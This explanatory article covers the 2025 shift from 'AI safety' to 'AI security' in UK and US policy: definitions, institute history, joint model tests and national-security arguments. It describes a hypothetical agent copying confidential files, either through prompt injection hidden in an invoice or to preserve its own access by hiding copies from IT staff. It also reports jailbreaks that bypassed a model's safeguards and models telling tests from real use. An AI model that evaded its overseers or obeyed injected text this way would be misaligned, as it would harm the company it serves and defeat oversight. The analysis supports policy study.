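# The shift from AI safety to AI security in government since 2025

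## What "safety" and "security" mean in AI policy

The shift from AI safety to AI security is a change in how governments, mainly in the United Kingdom and the United States, name and describe their work on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). In February 2025 the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and in June 2025 the US turned its own into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both are public bodies that test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

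How much a new name matters depends on what "safety" and "security" mean. In everyday English they mean nearly the same thing. Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and computing have long distinguished them, but in two different ways. Some of the dangers that most worry governments count as safety problems under one definition and security problems under the other.

### Two ways of telling them apart

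Many engineers distinguish safety from security by the cause of harm. They use safety to mean protection against accidents, such as a worn part, a storm or a tired operator, and security to mean protection against people who intend to do damage. *Sustaining Security and Safety in ICT* (2022), a paper on society's dependence on digital technology, describes the fundamental difference as the presence or absence of an intelligent, malicious adversary, who can act outside the limits the designers had in mind.

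In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) want AI researchers to use "safety" for protection against accidents and "security" for protection against attackers. They illustrate the distinction with a message that Alice sends to Bob. Because noise on the line may garble the message, Alice attaches a checksum, a short number that anyone can compute from the text. Bob computes it again, and if the two numbers differ, he knows there was an error. But an eavesdropper, Eve, could change the message and attach a new checksum without Bob noticing. To prevent this, Alice needs a message authentication code, which she computes from the message and a secret key that only she and Bob hold. Noise and Eve could alter the text in the same way, but the checksum would detect only the change caused by noise.

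Security specialists also plan for the worst case, while safety specialists work with probabilities, because attacks are harder to predict than accidents. In *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) observe that engineers can usually estimate the rate of accidents from past data, whereas attackers keep changing their methods and look for the weakest point. An attacker who knows how to trigger a fault can cause it every time, even if it would occur by chance only once in a million runs.

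Other engineers distinguish the two terms by the direction of harm. *Formalized Risk Assessment for Safety and Security* (2017) adopts an idea from Axelrod's earlier work: safety means that the system must not harm the world, and security means that the world must not harm the system. Qi and colleagues apply this distinction to AI. Safety problems include a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian and, as a more distant risk, a rogue AI. Security problems include poisoned training data and attacks that extract confidential data from a finished model.

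Cause and direction go together so often that many writers use both at once. *The SEMA referential framework* (Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet, 2010) separates them into two axes, system–environment for direction and malicious–accidental for cause, which give SEMA its name. The paper addresses critical infrastructure, where people from several engineering disciplines have to agree on the risks of one installation and may not notice that they mean different things by the same word. It plots the definitions used in power grids, nuclear generation and telecommunications on these axes and finds inconsistencies and overlaps.

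The grid is useful for AI because it shows where the two definitions differ. Under both, a reactor leak caused by a stuck valve is a safety failure, and a hacker shutting down the control room is a security failure. But much of AI policy concerns people using a working system to harm others, and the classification of those cases depends on the definition. If a terrorist gets help with a pathogen from a chatbot, this is a security problem by cause, because the actor is malicious. It is a safety problem by direction, because the chatbot is undamaged and the harm falls on people outside it.

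### What governments have meant by the words

The UK government initially distinguished AI safety from AI security by whether AI was the source or the target of harm. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the institute's founding paper, defined AI safety as the understanding, prevention and mitigation of harms from AI, whether "deliberate or accidental". It defined AI security as protecting AI systems from malicious actors who might disrupt, damage or steal them, or leak information about them. Under these definitions, a terrorist's use of a chatbot was a safety issue, while a spy's theft of the chatbot's code was a security issue. The institute was to work on both.

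Scientists advising governments make much the same distinction. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls a system safe if it is unlikely to cause harm, whether through malicious misuse or malfunction, and secure if it can withstand technical interference such as a cyberattack. This is how "AI safety" became the broad policy term before 2025 for preventing serious harm from AI, whatever the cause.

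In 2025 officials began using "security" in another sense, that of "national security". The UK government's press release on its institute's new name, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, lists chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Security in this sense means protecting the country and its people from harmful uses of AI systems. American officials left "security" out of their institute's new name but chose similar subjects: cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025).

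The British definitions of 2023 counted every item on both lists as AI safety, at least where someone used AI to do the harm. Since 2025, policymakers have used "AI security" to mean protection against AI-related threats to the nation and the public, above all from hostile actors. Engineers still use the phrase for the protection of AI systems themselves. Lin and colleagues define it as resilience against intentional attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations. A model that leaks its training data to hackers is insecure in the engineers' sense even if the leak harms no nation.

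### Misuse, misalignment and other terms

Misuse means deliberately using an AI system to cause harm. Some engineers use the word more broadly. Lin and colleagues, for example, include a user who innocently relies on a chatbot's wrong medical advice. In government documents the word nearly always implies intent, and Bengio and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by writing "malicious use".

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways training can cause it. Developers may set an objective that only approximates what they want, and the system learns to satisfy the approximation. Or the system may learn an aim that fits all its training data but makes it act in unintended ways in unfamiliar situations. A developer, a user and the wider society can also want different things from the same system, which makes it hard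 to decide whose intentions count.

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The British founding paper uses a broader definition, in which human overseers can no longer effectively constrain what a system does. A misaligned system that its operator notices and switches off within the hour meets neither definition. One that evades its operator for a week, until a specialist team shuts it down, might meet only the British definition.

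Bengio and colleagues classify loss of control as a kind of malfunction, alongside ordinary unreliability, and separate it from malicious use. They also have a category for systemic risks, such as labour market disruption or the erosion of human autonomy, which can arise without an attacker or a defect in the system.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. A tester might check whether a model gives a novice real help with a chemical weapon, or whether it deceives its operator. The UK institute said from the start that it did not intend to certify systems as safe based on these tests. This caution is reasonable, since Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so evaluators may miss a dangerous capability before release.

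Safeguards are measures to keep an AI system from causing harm, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests and filtering its inputs and outputs. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets past these measures, and a dispute about jailbreaks shows that the choice between safety and security has practical effects. Critics say that jailbreaks hardly matter because the bomb-making advice researchers extract from a chatbot is too naive to help anyone. From the standpoint of safety, they have a point. Qi and colleagues reply from the standpoint of security that an attacker broke a safeguard that was supposed to hold, which is a failure whatever the quality of the advice. They expect broken safeguards to allow more harm as models improve, so it makes sense to study them now.

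### One theft, four causes

An AI agent is a system that carries out complex tasks with little or no human oversight, using tools such as a web browser or an email account. Suppose a company gives an agent access to its files and network, and the agent copies a folder of confidential files to a server outside the company. There are at least four possible explanations.

(a) A thief told it to. Somebody with a stolen password typed the request, and the agent carried it out like any other.

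(b) An attacker hid a line of text in a supplier's invoice, ordering any AI system that read it to send the folder to a certain address. The agent mistook this text for an order from its employer. Specialists call this technique prompt injection, and Lin and colleagues class it as a security breach.

(c) The agent was pursuing an unintended aim. Its training had rewarded it for finishing tasks, and it had learned to preserve its access to the files. When the IT department scheduled a clean-up, the agent made a copy where the department could not delete it.

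(d) The agent made a mistake. Staff had asked for a backup, and it confused two servers with similar names.

If we classify the cases by cause, (a) and (b) are security failures, and (c) and (d) are safety failures. If we classify them by the direction of harm, the answer depends on what counts as the system. If the system is the agent alone, all four are safety failures because the agent harms the company it works for each time. Case (b) is also a security failure because the attacker attacked the agent first. If the system is the company's whole network, (a) is also a security failure because the thief is attacking that network.

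A government can define an institute's mandate by who is behind a harm or by how bad the harm is.

| Why the agent copied the files | Mandate defined by hostile actors | Mandate defined by severity of harm |
|---|---|---|
| (a) A thief told it to (misuse) | Inside | Inside if the harm is severe |
| (b) An attacker planted an instruction (prompt injection) | Inside | Inside if the harm is severe |
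| (c) It pursued an unintended aim (misalignment) | Outside, unless the AI system itself counts as hostile | Inside if the harm is severe |
| (d) It made a mistake (malfunction) | Outside | Inside if the harm is severe |

A mandate defined by severity covers either all four cases or none of them, depending on what the folder contains. The design of a nerve agent is equally dangerous however it got out, while last year's expense claims would not concern a national institute in any of the four cases.

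Case (c) is the one people will argue about under a mandate defined by hostile actors. Lin and colleagues classify misaligned objectives as a safety problem because no malicious person is involved. Yet an agent that hides copies from the IT department is purposeful and adapts to countermeasures, so in those respects it resembles a human attacker more than a natural hazard. Officials could treat such a system as a threat in its own right, but they would have to say so, because most readers take a hostile actor to be a person, a gang or a state.

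In practice, the server logs may look much the same in (b), (c) and (d), so an institute that deals only with hostile actors must first rule out misalignment and error, which requires people who understand both. Its evaluations would only partly overlap with those of an institute that covers everything. Testing whether the agent can smuggle files out without setting off an alarm helps assess (a), (b) and (c). To learn how likely (c) is, testers must also watch what the agent does when nobody has told it to steal anything, and they have little reason to do so if their mandate mentions only hostile actors.

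### Languages with a single word

Many languages use one word for both safety and security, which makes the distinction harder to draw. Sarah Spiekermann gives the examples of German *Sicherheit*, Spanish *seguridad*, Portuguese *segurança* and Swedish *säkerhet*. The old and new names of the UK institute can be identical when translated into German.

The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security", so translators into English have to choose. Translations published by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, use both. One Chinese standard came with the English title *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service*, but CSET's translator rendered *anquan* as "safety" in most cases. In CSET's translation of the *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper (2019 Edition)*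 (2019), the word mostly appears as "security". The phrase "AI safety" in a Chinese policy statement therefore may not reflect Western concerns. *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), from China Media Project, makes this point about a pledge by Chinese technology companies.

*Not All Anquan Is the Same* (Zhao, 2026) begins with the British renaming, as proof that English-speaking officials do not consider "safety" and "security" interchangeable. Zhao proposes that Chinese engineers keep *anquan* for safety and adopt *anbao*, which already means the guarding of people and premises, for security. Zhao would leave the names of laws and standards unchanged and introduce *anbao* through papers, textbooks and project documents, where writers could give the official term and the more exact one side by side.

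### Should the terms be merged?

The best reason to merge the terms is that the harms overlap. Zhao opposes a merger but notes that a cyberattack can make a medical device give the wrong dose, and that an emergency maintenance password, added for safety, can let an intruder in. Some specialists use the slogan "if it is not secure, it is not safe". Intent can also be hard to establish. Qi and colleagues mention users who feed a chatbot hostile prompts out of curiosity or for fun, as happened with Microsoft's Tay in 2016. These users are neither attackers in the usual sense nor victims of an accident. An institute that uses one broad term does not have to classify such cases before it starts work. Even Lin and colleagues, who want a sharp boundary, accept that a broad meaning of "AI safety" can be useful in high-level policy and public debate.

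But there is evidence that safety and security work need different tools. Zhao gives the example of a self-driving car whose makers argue that they have dealt with every hazardous situation they identified. An attacker who gets a false software update past the signature check could change how the car perceives the road, and the makers' argument would no longer hold. Reviewers who use one word for both kinds of problem may check the list of hazards and never ask who can sign an update. Zhao also addresses the objection that safety and security are too intertwined to separate, answering that causes, symptoms and treatments are intertwined in medicine too, and doctors still need a word for each.

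Zhao's argument is persuasive for engineering, but it does not show that governments need separate institutions. In the nuclear field, diplomats negotiated safety and security separately, so the rules and information-sharing for each also developed separately. Qi and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency has more recently suggested that the two communities would benefit from closer cooperation. One institute can do both kinds of work if its mandate names both, as the British founding paper did.

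Using "safety" or "security" alone as an umbrella term can cause misunderstandings, because people in different fields interpret the words differently. The US National Science Foundation's programme on safe learning systems excluded research on defending those systems against adversaries, so a security researcher who read "safe" broadly would have submitted an ineligible proposal. In 2024, Qi and colleagues worried that academics would call for "AI safety" rules intended to cover attackers, and that policymakers with a narrower definition would leave attackers out. Similarly, an official who takes "AI security" to mean defence against hostile people will leave risks from misaligned or mistaken AI agents out of the programme, perhaps without realising that this was a choice.

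## How governments set up AI safety institutes, 2023 to 2024

The UK and the US both founded their institutes in November 2023. The British government built its institute from an existing team inside a ministry, and American officials set theirs up to carry out a presidential order. The founding documents covered far more than hostile actors, but the joint tests that the two institutes published dealt mostly with subjects that officials would later call security.

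### From taskforce to institute in Britain

The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, announced a taskforce on advanced AI in April 2023. Its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, arrived in June, and the team adopted the name Frontier AI Taskforce in September. In its first progress report (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023), Hogarth recalls that when he arrived, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had roughly 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, who had paused his PhD to take the job. He argued that a neutral third party had to develop tests for AI models, because otherwise AI companies would be "marking their own homework".

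Hogarth's early partners covered a wide range of risks. ARC Evals, a non-profit, had already tested whether models could replicate and adapt on their own. Trail of Bits, a security firm, worked on cyber risks, and the Collective Intelligence Project sent its two founders to help develop social evaluations. By the end of October the research team's capacity had tripled. The second report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) also announced that the taskforce had hired Rumman Chowdhury, an expert in evaluating the social harms of frontier models.

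In *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, Donelan (2023) told a House of Lords committee that Sunak had announced the institute on 26 October. It opened on 2 November, at the end of the first global AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The institute took over the Taskforce's research and evaluations. *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* (Markson, 2023) reported that the department kept the Taskforce's other jobs, which were finding uses for AI in public services and strengthening Britain's own AI capabilities.

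In the founding paper, the UK government gave the institute the mission of minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The institute was to evaluate advanced systems, do basic safety research and share information with other governments, companies and the public. 28 countries signed a declaration on AI safety at the summit, and talks on linking national institutes followed in 2024.

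### Executive Order 14110 and the American institute

On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), on the "safe, secure, and trustworthy" development and use of AI. The first of its eight guiding principles was that AI must be safe and secure, and another committed the administration to equity and civil rights.

Biden gave much of the technical work to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and technical standards. NIST had 270 days to write guidelines for safe and secure AI and to start work on benchmarks for dangerous capabilities, such as in cybersecurity and biosecurity. It also had to write procedures for red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws.

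The order included a compulsory part as well. Using the Defense Production Act, a law on supplies for national defence, Biden told the Commerce Department to require reports from developers of "dual-use foundation models". These are large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. The definition had three examples of such a risk:

- making it much easier for non-experts to design or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
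- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automating the search for software flaws;
- evading human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation.

Loss of control appeared in the same legal definition as weapons and hacking. Companies had to report their training plans, their red-team results and how they protected their model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Until Commerce set its own criteria, this requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ if it learned mainly from biological sequence data, such as DNA.

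The order assigned these tasks to NIST and the Commerce Department. NIST then set up the US institute at Biden's direction, according to the Commerce Department, and published a strategic vision for it in May 2024. The vision had two principles, that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science. Nextgov's *NIST unveils strategic vision for AI safety work* (2024) reported that its goals included advancing the science of AI safety and spreading good practice. These goals were too general to show which dangers the institute should study first. The Biden administration's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), issued that October, was more specific.

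### What each remit covered

The British paper set out four areas for evaluation. No single American document has the same structure, so the table combines the 2023 order with the 2024 memorandum.

| Area | UK institute | US institute |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Cybercrime, biological and chemical science, weapons acquisition, persuasion, disinformation campaigns | Offensive cyber operations, biological and chemical weapons (the Energy Department led on nuclear risk) |
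| Societal impacts, including bias | Biased outputs, systemic discrimination, privacy, psychological harm, manipulation, effects on democracy | "As appropriate": discrimination and bias, privacy, freedom of expression; also guidance on harassment and impersonation |
| Safety of the system itself | Strength of safeguards, cybersecurity, protection of model weights | Red-teaming guidelines, secure software development, tests of safety and security measures |
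| Loss of control | Deceiving operators, replicating autonomously, adapting to human attempts to intervene | Evading human oversight, carrying out malicious behaviour autonomously, automating the development of other dangerous models |

Both remits covered all four areas, but the British one gave much more weight to bias. In the American memorandum, bias testing came after the security risks and only "as appropriate". The UK government's founding paper listed bias among the evaluation priorities, and its possible research projects included techniques for finding bias in training data. This is hard to reconcile with a February 2025 statement, published by UK Parliament, in which the British technology secretary said the institute's work did not centre on bias and described its new name as a better reflection of priorities the team had "always focussed on".

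The two governments also described loss of control differently. The British paper mentioned "abilities and tendencies", so testers could examine what a model was inclined to do as well as what it could do. The tests Biden ordered in the memorandum concerned capabilities. Research on misalignment also needs evidence about tendencies, and American policy did leave room for such research. The order's definition of red-teaming included searching for unforeseen, undesirable behaviour, and Biden told Commerce and other agencies in the memorandum to prioritise AI safety research, which could include interpretability, the study of how models work internally.

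### Money, staff and legal powers

The UK institute had much more money than its US counterpart. The UK government put an initial £100 million into the Taskforce and promised to maintain 2024–25 funding levels each year until the end of the decade, provided the institute could show it still needed the money. Congress gave the US institute $10 million for the 2024 fiscal year. *AI Highlights from the Biden Administration's FY2025 Budget Proposal*, published by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, put the £100 million at more than ten times the US figure. This compares a start-up investment with one year's appropriation, so the annual gap may have been smaller.

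NIST's overall budget also fell by more than 10 percent in the same year, according to *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity* (2025), a memo from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). NIST was asking for another $47.7 million and had a growing backlog of building repairs.

In February 2024 the UK AI Safety Institute had 23 technical researchers and aimed for 50 to 60 by the end of the year. By May it had more than 30, according to its *Fourth progress report* (2024). The American institute, under its director Elizabeth Kelly, could also draw on specialists in other parts of government, especially the Energy Department's national laboratories.

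Neither institute could force a company to hand over a model or stop a release. The British institute's founding paper ruled out regulatory powers and responsibility for release decisions. In May 2024 a House of Commons committee praised the institute's team but expressed "major concern" that it could not access developers' future models, Research Professional News reported. That month the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, questioned the reliance on voluntary testing, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*. The AI Safety Institute was declining to name the models it had tested. It still had no regulatory powers in March 2025, when Clark (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, answered a parliamentary question on the subject by referring to future legislation.

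In the US, Executive Order 14110 required companies to report information about their models to the Commerce Department, including the results of their own tests. This requirement did not give the institute a right to test the models itself, so the institute needed the companies' consent.

### The access agreements and the first joint test

Anthropic and OpenAI gave that consent in August 2024. Under the agreements announced in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive major new models from both companies before and after public release. It would also work with the companies on ways to measure and reduce risks and planned to give them feedback together with the UK institute. The agreements were not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). The US and UK governments had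 already agreed in April to coordinate their institutes' testing, standards and research.

The US and UK AI safety institutes first published joint test results for an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They ran separate tests, gave Anthropic their findings before the model's release on 22 October 2024 and published a summary in November. They compared the model with its predecessor and with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* covers four domains.

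In biology, the US institute found the model about as good as the others at multiple-choice questions on research tasks, and in most cases well below human experts. When the institute gave it specialised software for analysing biological data, it sometimes beat the experts. The British institute did not publish its biology findings.

In the American cybersecurity test, the model solved 13 of 40 public challenges (32.5%) and the best of the other models solved 14 (35%), a difference too small to mean much. The British testers used 47 cybersecurity challenges, most of them private. The model solved 36% of those at "apprentice" level, and the best of the other models solved 29%.

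The third domain was software and AI development. In the American test, the model worked as an agent and had to improve the quality or speed of other machine-learning models. It averaged 57% on a scale where 100% was the best improvement humans had achieved, while the best comparison model averaged 48%. In the British tests, it was slightly ahead on software engineering, at 66% to 64%, and further ahead on general reasoning, at 47% to 35%.

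The safeguards did worst in the tests. American testers bypassed them in most cases with publicly available jailbreaks, and British testers, who also used jailbreaks of their own, bypassed them routinely. NIST called all the findings preliminary because time and resources were limited.

Later models soon surpassed these scores. None of the four domains covered bias, and none directly tested whether the model would deceive its operators. The third domain came close to testing the use of AI to build more powerful AI, which the British paper had treated as a loss-of-control problem. When the institutes tested OpenAI's o1 in December, NIST listed the domains as cyber, biology, and software and AI development. The absence of bias from these two tests suggests that social harms were not what the institutes most wanted to check before a release. It does not mean that nobody worked on them, since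 the UK institute had a research director for societal impacts, the Oxford neuroscientist Chris Summerfield.

### How much of the early work was security work

British security officials had a say from the beginning. Hogarth's advisory board included Anne Keast-Butler, the director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, as well as the deputy national security adviser for intelligence, defence and security and the chief scientific adviser for national security. They sat alongside Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Paul Christiano, a leading researcher on preventing misalignment. The government also used national security to justify having a state institute. It argued that companies and universities could do safety research, but only governments could run tests that required very sensitive knowledge, such as details of weapons. By May 2024 the institute said its evaluations emphasised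 national security risks.

The memorandum of October 2024 gave the US institute a formal role in national security and made it the government's main contact with AI developers for voluntary testing. The institute had 180 days to seek tests of at least two frontier models before their release, and it had to report to the president, through the national security adviser, at least once a year.

Biden also split the testing into classified and unclassified work, with the institute leading the unclassified tests. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence, was to develop classified tests of cyber capabilities, and the Energy Department was to test for nuclear and radiological risks. The institute and other agencies had to draw up a plan for classified chemical and biological tests. A good deal of American testing would therefore have been secret under Biden's plan too,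 although other agencies were to share their results with the institute as far as classification allowed.

In November 2024 the institute began chairing a new task force, Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). Its first members came from the Defense Department, including the NSA, and from Homeland Security, the National Institutes of Health, and the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories. They would develop tests and run joint risk assessments on subjects from nuclear security to conventional military capabilities. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes this as putting a "whole-of-government approach to AI safety" into practice, so officials in 2024 evidently considered such work part of AI safety. The task force continued after the institute was renamed and had participants from more than ten agencies by May 2026.

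### Republican criticism before the 2024 election

Republicans criticized Executive Order 14110 over regulation and free speech. In December 2023, Donald Trump promised to cancel it and to ban the use of AI to censor Americans. In their July 2024 platform, Republicans pledged to repeal the order, arguing that it hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas on AI. They wanted AI development rooted in free speech instead.

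The complaint about regulation had some basis, because Biden had imposed the reporting duty through an existing defence law, without a new vote in Congress. But the duty applied to only a handful of very large models, and the institute regulated nobody.

The censorship argument was less direct. If officials help decide which outputs count as biased or harmful, companies may restrict what their models say to please them, even without being ordered to. Critics could point to the order, which named bias and disinformation among the harms of AI and "discriminatory outputs" among the flaws red teams should look for. The institutes also acknowledged in the Claude report that what counts as a harmful request is often subjective. But Biden's memorandum listed freedom of expression among the rights that testing should protect, and the joint tests of 2024 covered hacking, biology and software, not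 political opinions. The critics had a better case against the breadth of the remit than against those tests.

Not all Republicans opposed the institute. Two Republican senators, Todd Young and Mike Rounds, joined two Democrats in praising its first $10 million, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Colleagues Lead Effort to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*. But the institute existed because of an order that Trump had promised to cancel, and he revoked that order when he returned to office in January 2025. That month he issued a new order telling his advisers to review everything agencies had done under the old one (Federal Register, 2025). The October 2024 memorandum remained in force until Trump replaced it in June 2026. The White House complained in *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) that the old memorandum had burdened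 the adoption of AI with "ideological mandates".

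## Why some AI safety advocates argued from national security

Before either government dropped "safety" from its institute's name, some of the people most worried about losing control of AI had begun to present that risk as a national security problem. They still considered misalignment a serious danger, but they thought security agencies had more power to deal with it than a small civilian institute. They also thought politicians would listen more readily to warnings about China or bioweapons than to warnings about misaligned AI.

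There is no good evidence that these advocates' writing caused the renamings. British security officials were advising the Frontier AI Taskforce in 2023, before the main texts appeared, and one of those texts came out in March 2025, after the UK institute was renamed.

### Money, authority and secrecy

The US institute had little money and no power to compel companies. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of OpenAI's Superalignment team, published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay about a much larger role for government. He expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do complex knowledge work at least as well as people, by about 2027, and superintelligence, which far exceeds human abilities, soon afterwards. In the chapter *The Project* he predicted that the US government would then take charge. The leading companies would merge more or less voluntarily,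 Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

Aschenbrenner thought only the state could protect such a project from foreign spies, because it can vet employees intensively, threaten them with prison for leaks and guard data centres like military bases. He also objected to letting a company's chief executive command what would be the most powerful weapon in existence. On safety, he doubted that regulators could keep up. He imagined officials deciding whether to delay a training run by three months because the alignment measurements look ambiguous, while intelligence agencies report that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. He thought a government chain of command could at least make that decision, though he was not confident it would decide well.

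He described all this mainly as a forecast, but he also called the Project the only sane option. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected that the essay's claims that AGI was imminent rested on assumptions that needed further scrutiny. The timing matters because ordinary regulation is more likely to work if AGI takes longer to arrive.

### Protecting model weights

Safety and security overlap most clearly in protecting model weights. A finished model is a large file, and anyone who steals it can get around its safeguards. Good security can also help contain a misaligned model, for example if developers build and test it on a cluster with no connection to outside networks. According to *Situational Awareness*, Google DeepMind admitted in 2024 that its security was at level 0 on a scale where a company would need level 4 to have a chance against the most capable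 states.

Aschenbrenner also argued that an American lead of one or two years would leave a reasonable margin for making superintelligence safe, while a lead of one or two months would leave none. He warned that a single theft could reduce the longer lead to the shorter one. This is plausible, but a lead helps safety only if the leader uses some of the extra time to proceed cautiously, and Aschenbrenner himself feared that competing companies would not.

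Others who argued from security wanted less protection for model weights. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed keeping the weights from terrorists and disloyal employees, but thought it implausible to keep out the best intelligence services. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They pointed out that Chinese nationals made up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies, and argued that removing them all would drive talent abroad.

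### Dangers that officials could see

Misuse is easier to demonstrate than misalignment. A tester can show an official a chatbot explaining how to make a pathogen. Showing that a model has an unintended aim is much harder, especially if it behaves well whenever it detects a test. Aschenbrenner expected the first terrifying demonstrations, perhaps of AI helping novices make bioweapons or autonomously hacking critical systems, to help persuade Washington to act.

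In a June 2026 essay, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, cited his company's model Claude Mythos Preview, which had upset the cybersecurity world, as evidence that frontier models endangered finance, infrastructure and national security, The Decoder reported. He warned that biological risks and "serious AI autonomy risks" might soon follow, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Amodei used the model's hacking, which officials could already see, to argue for rules that would also cover less visible dangers.

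After Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, advocacy groups also had a political reason to argue from national security, because they needed to reach Republicans who distrusted the word "safety". Some of the groups Tech Brew (2025) contacted that February put their case in terms that suited the new administration. Varun Krovi of the Center for AI Safety's Action Fund recommended export controls on chips and support for American chip factories as steps towards "AI safety and security". Daniel Colson of the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for more cautious AI development, mentioned a strategic advantage over China as well as preventing catastrophic risks.

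### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* names three threats to national security: rival states, terrorists and AI systems that escape human control. A misaligned AI agent would therefore count as a security threat, even with no human enemy behind it.

Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about an "intelligence recursion," in which AI systems design their successors without human help. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if progress sped up only tenfold overall, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. They think that people who started such a process at full speed would probably lose control of it. Yet a government afraid of falling behind might accept a risk of 10 percent or more. Before the first atomic test, by contrast, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept at most a three-in-a-million chance of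 igniting the atmosphere.

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), modeled on the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If the US tried to build superintelligence first, China would have a reason to sabotage the project, because the US could either lose control of it and endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate China. The US would have the same reason to sabotage a Chinese project if China were ahead. Each side knows this, so neither makes the attempt.

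The sabotage could start with espionage and escalate to tampering with training data, cyberattacks on cooling systems and finally missile strikes. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary, and they want states to get better at cyberattacks so that they need not consider anything more destructive. They also recommend that states build data centres far from cities, agree on the steps of escalation and allow inspections. Building a data centre underground would not protect it much, because construction could take three to five times as long and a rival could sabotage it during that time.

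They reject an American Manhattan Project for similar reasons, since China could see the site by satellite and attack it before the work is finished. They disagree with Aschenbrenner on this point because he wants the US to win the race safely, while they want to make winning impossible.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers deterrence promising but finds several weaknesses in MAIM. Sabotage would probably slow AI development without stopping it permanently, and threatening it could lead to military escalation. If AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of ballistic attack would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and colleagues anticipated part of this problem and proposed that states agree not to fortify their data centres, but such an agreement requires some of the trust that deterrence was supposed to replace.

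### Keeping democracies ahead

Amodei's national security argument began with the balance of power. His October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* called for a coalition of democracies that would use AI to gain military superiority. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to American ones at a lower cost, and many people took this as proof that export controls on chips had failed. Amodei replied in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that AI smarter than almost all humans would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027 and would need millions of chips. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000. He argued that smugglers might be able to hide a billion dollars' worth of chips but were unlikely to hide a hundred billion dollars' worth.

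If China got millions of chips, Amodei argued, both countries would have powerful AI, and China might pull ahead by directing more of it to military uses. If China did not get them, the US and its allies would have a lead that they could perhaps make permanent, because AI systems can help build better ones. He said he wanted to prevent military dominance, not to deny the Chinese people advances in medicine or science. Amodei did not argue in the essay that an American lead would leave more time to prevent misalignment, so by itself the essay supports export controls more strongly than safety research.

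In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei counted dangers from AI itself as security risks, along with misuse by individuals and states. He opposed selling chips to China and supported supplying AI to American intelligence and defence agencies, as Anthropic was doing. But he warned that democratic governments could turn AI against their own citizens. He ruled out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda, and wanted close scrutiny of autonomous weapons. He also listed AI companies among the actors to worry about, after the Chinese Communist Party, democracies with advanced AI and undemocratic countries with large data centres.

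These limits did not reassure critics. Current Affairs accused Amodei of dividing the world into good democracies and bad autocracies while supplying AI to "the world's most lethal military machine". The physicist Max Tegmark called the plan for a coalition of democracies fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security interests. He also described a growing split in the AI safety community, in which one camp considers superintelligence inevitable and wants its own side to build it first and safely.

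### The argument that a race defeats itself

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the assumptions used to justify a race to superintelligence also make racing extremely dangerous. They accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this.

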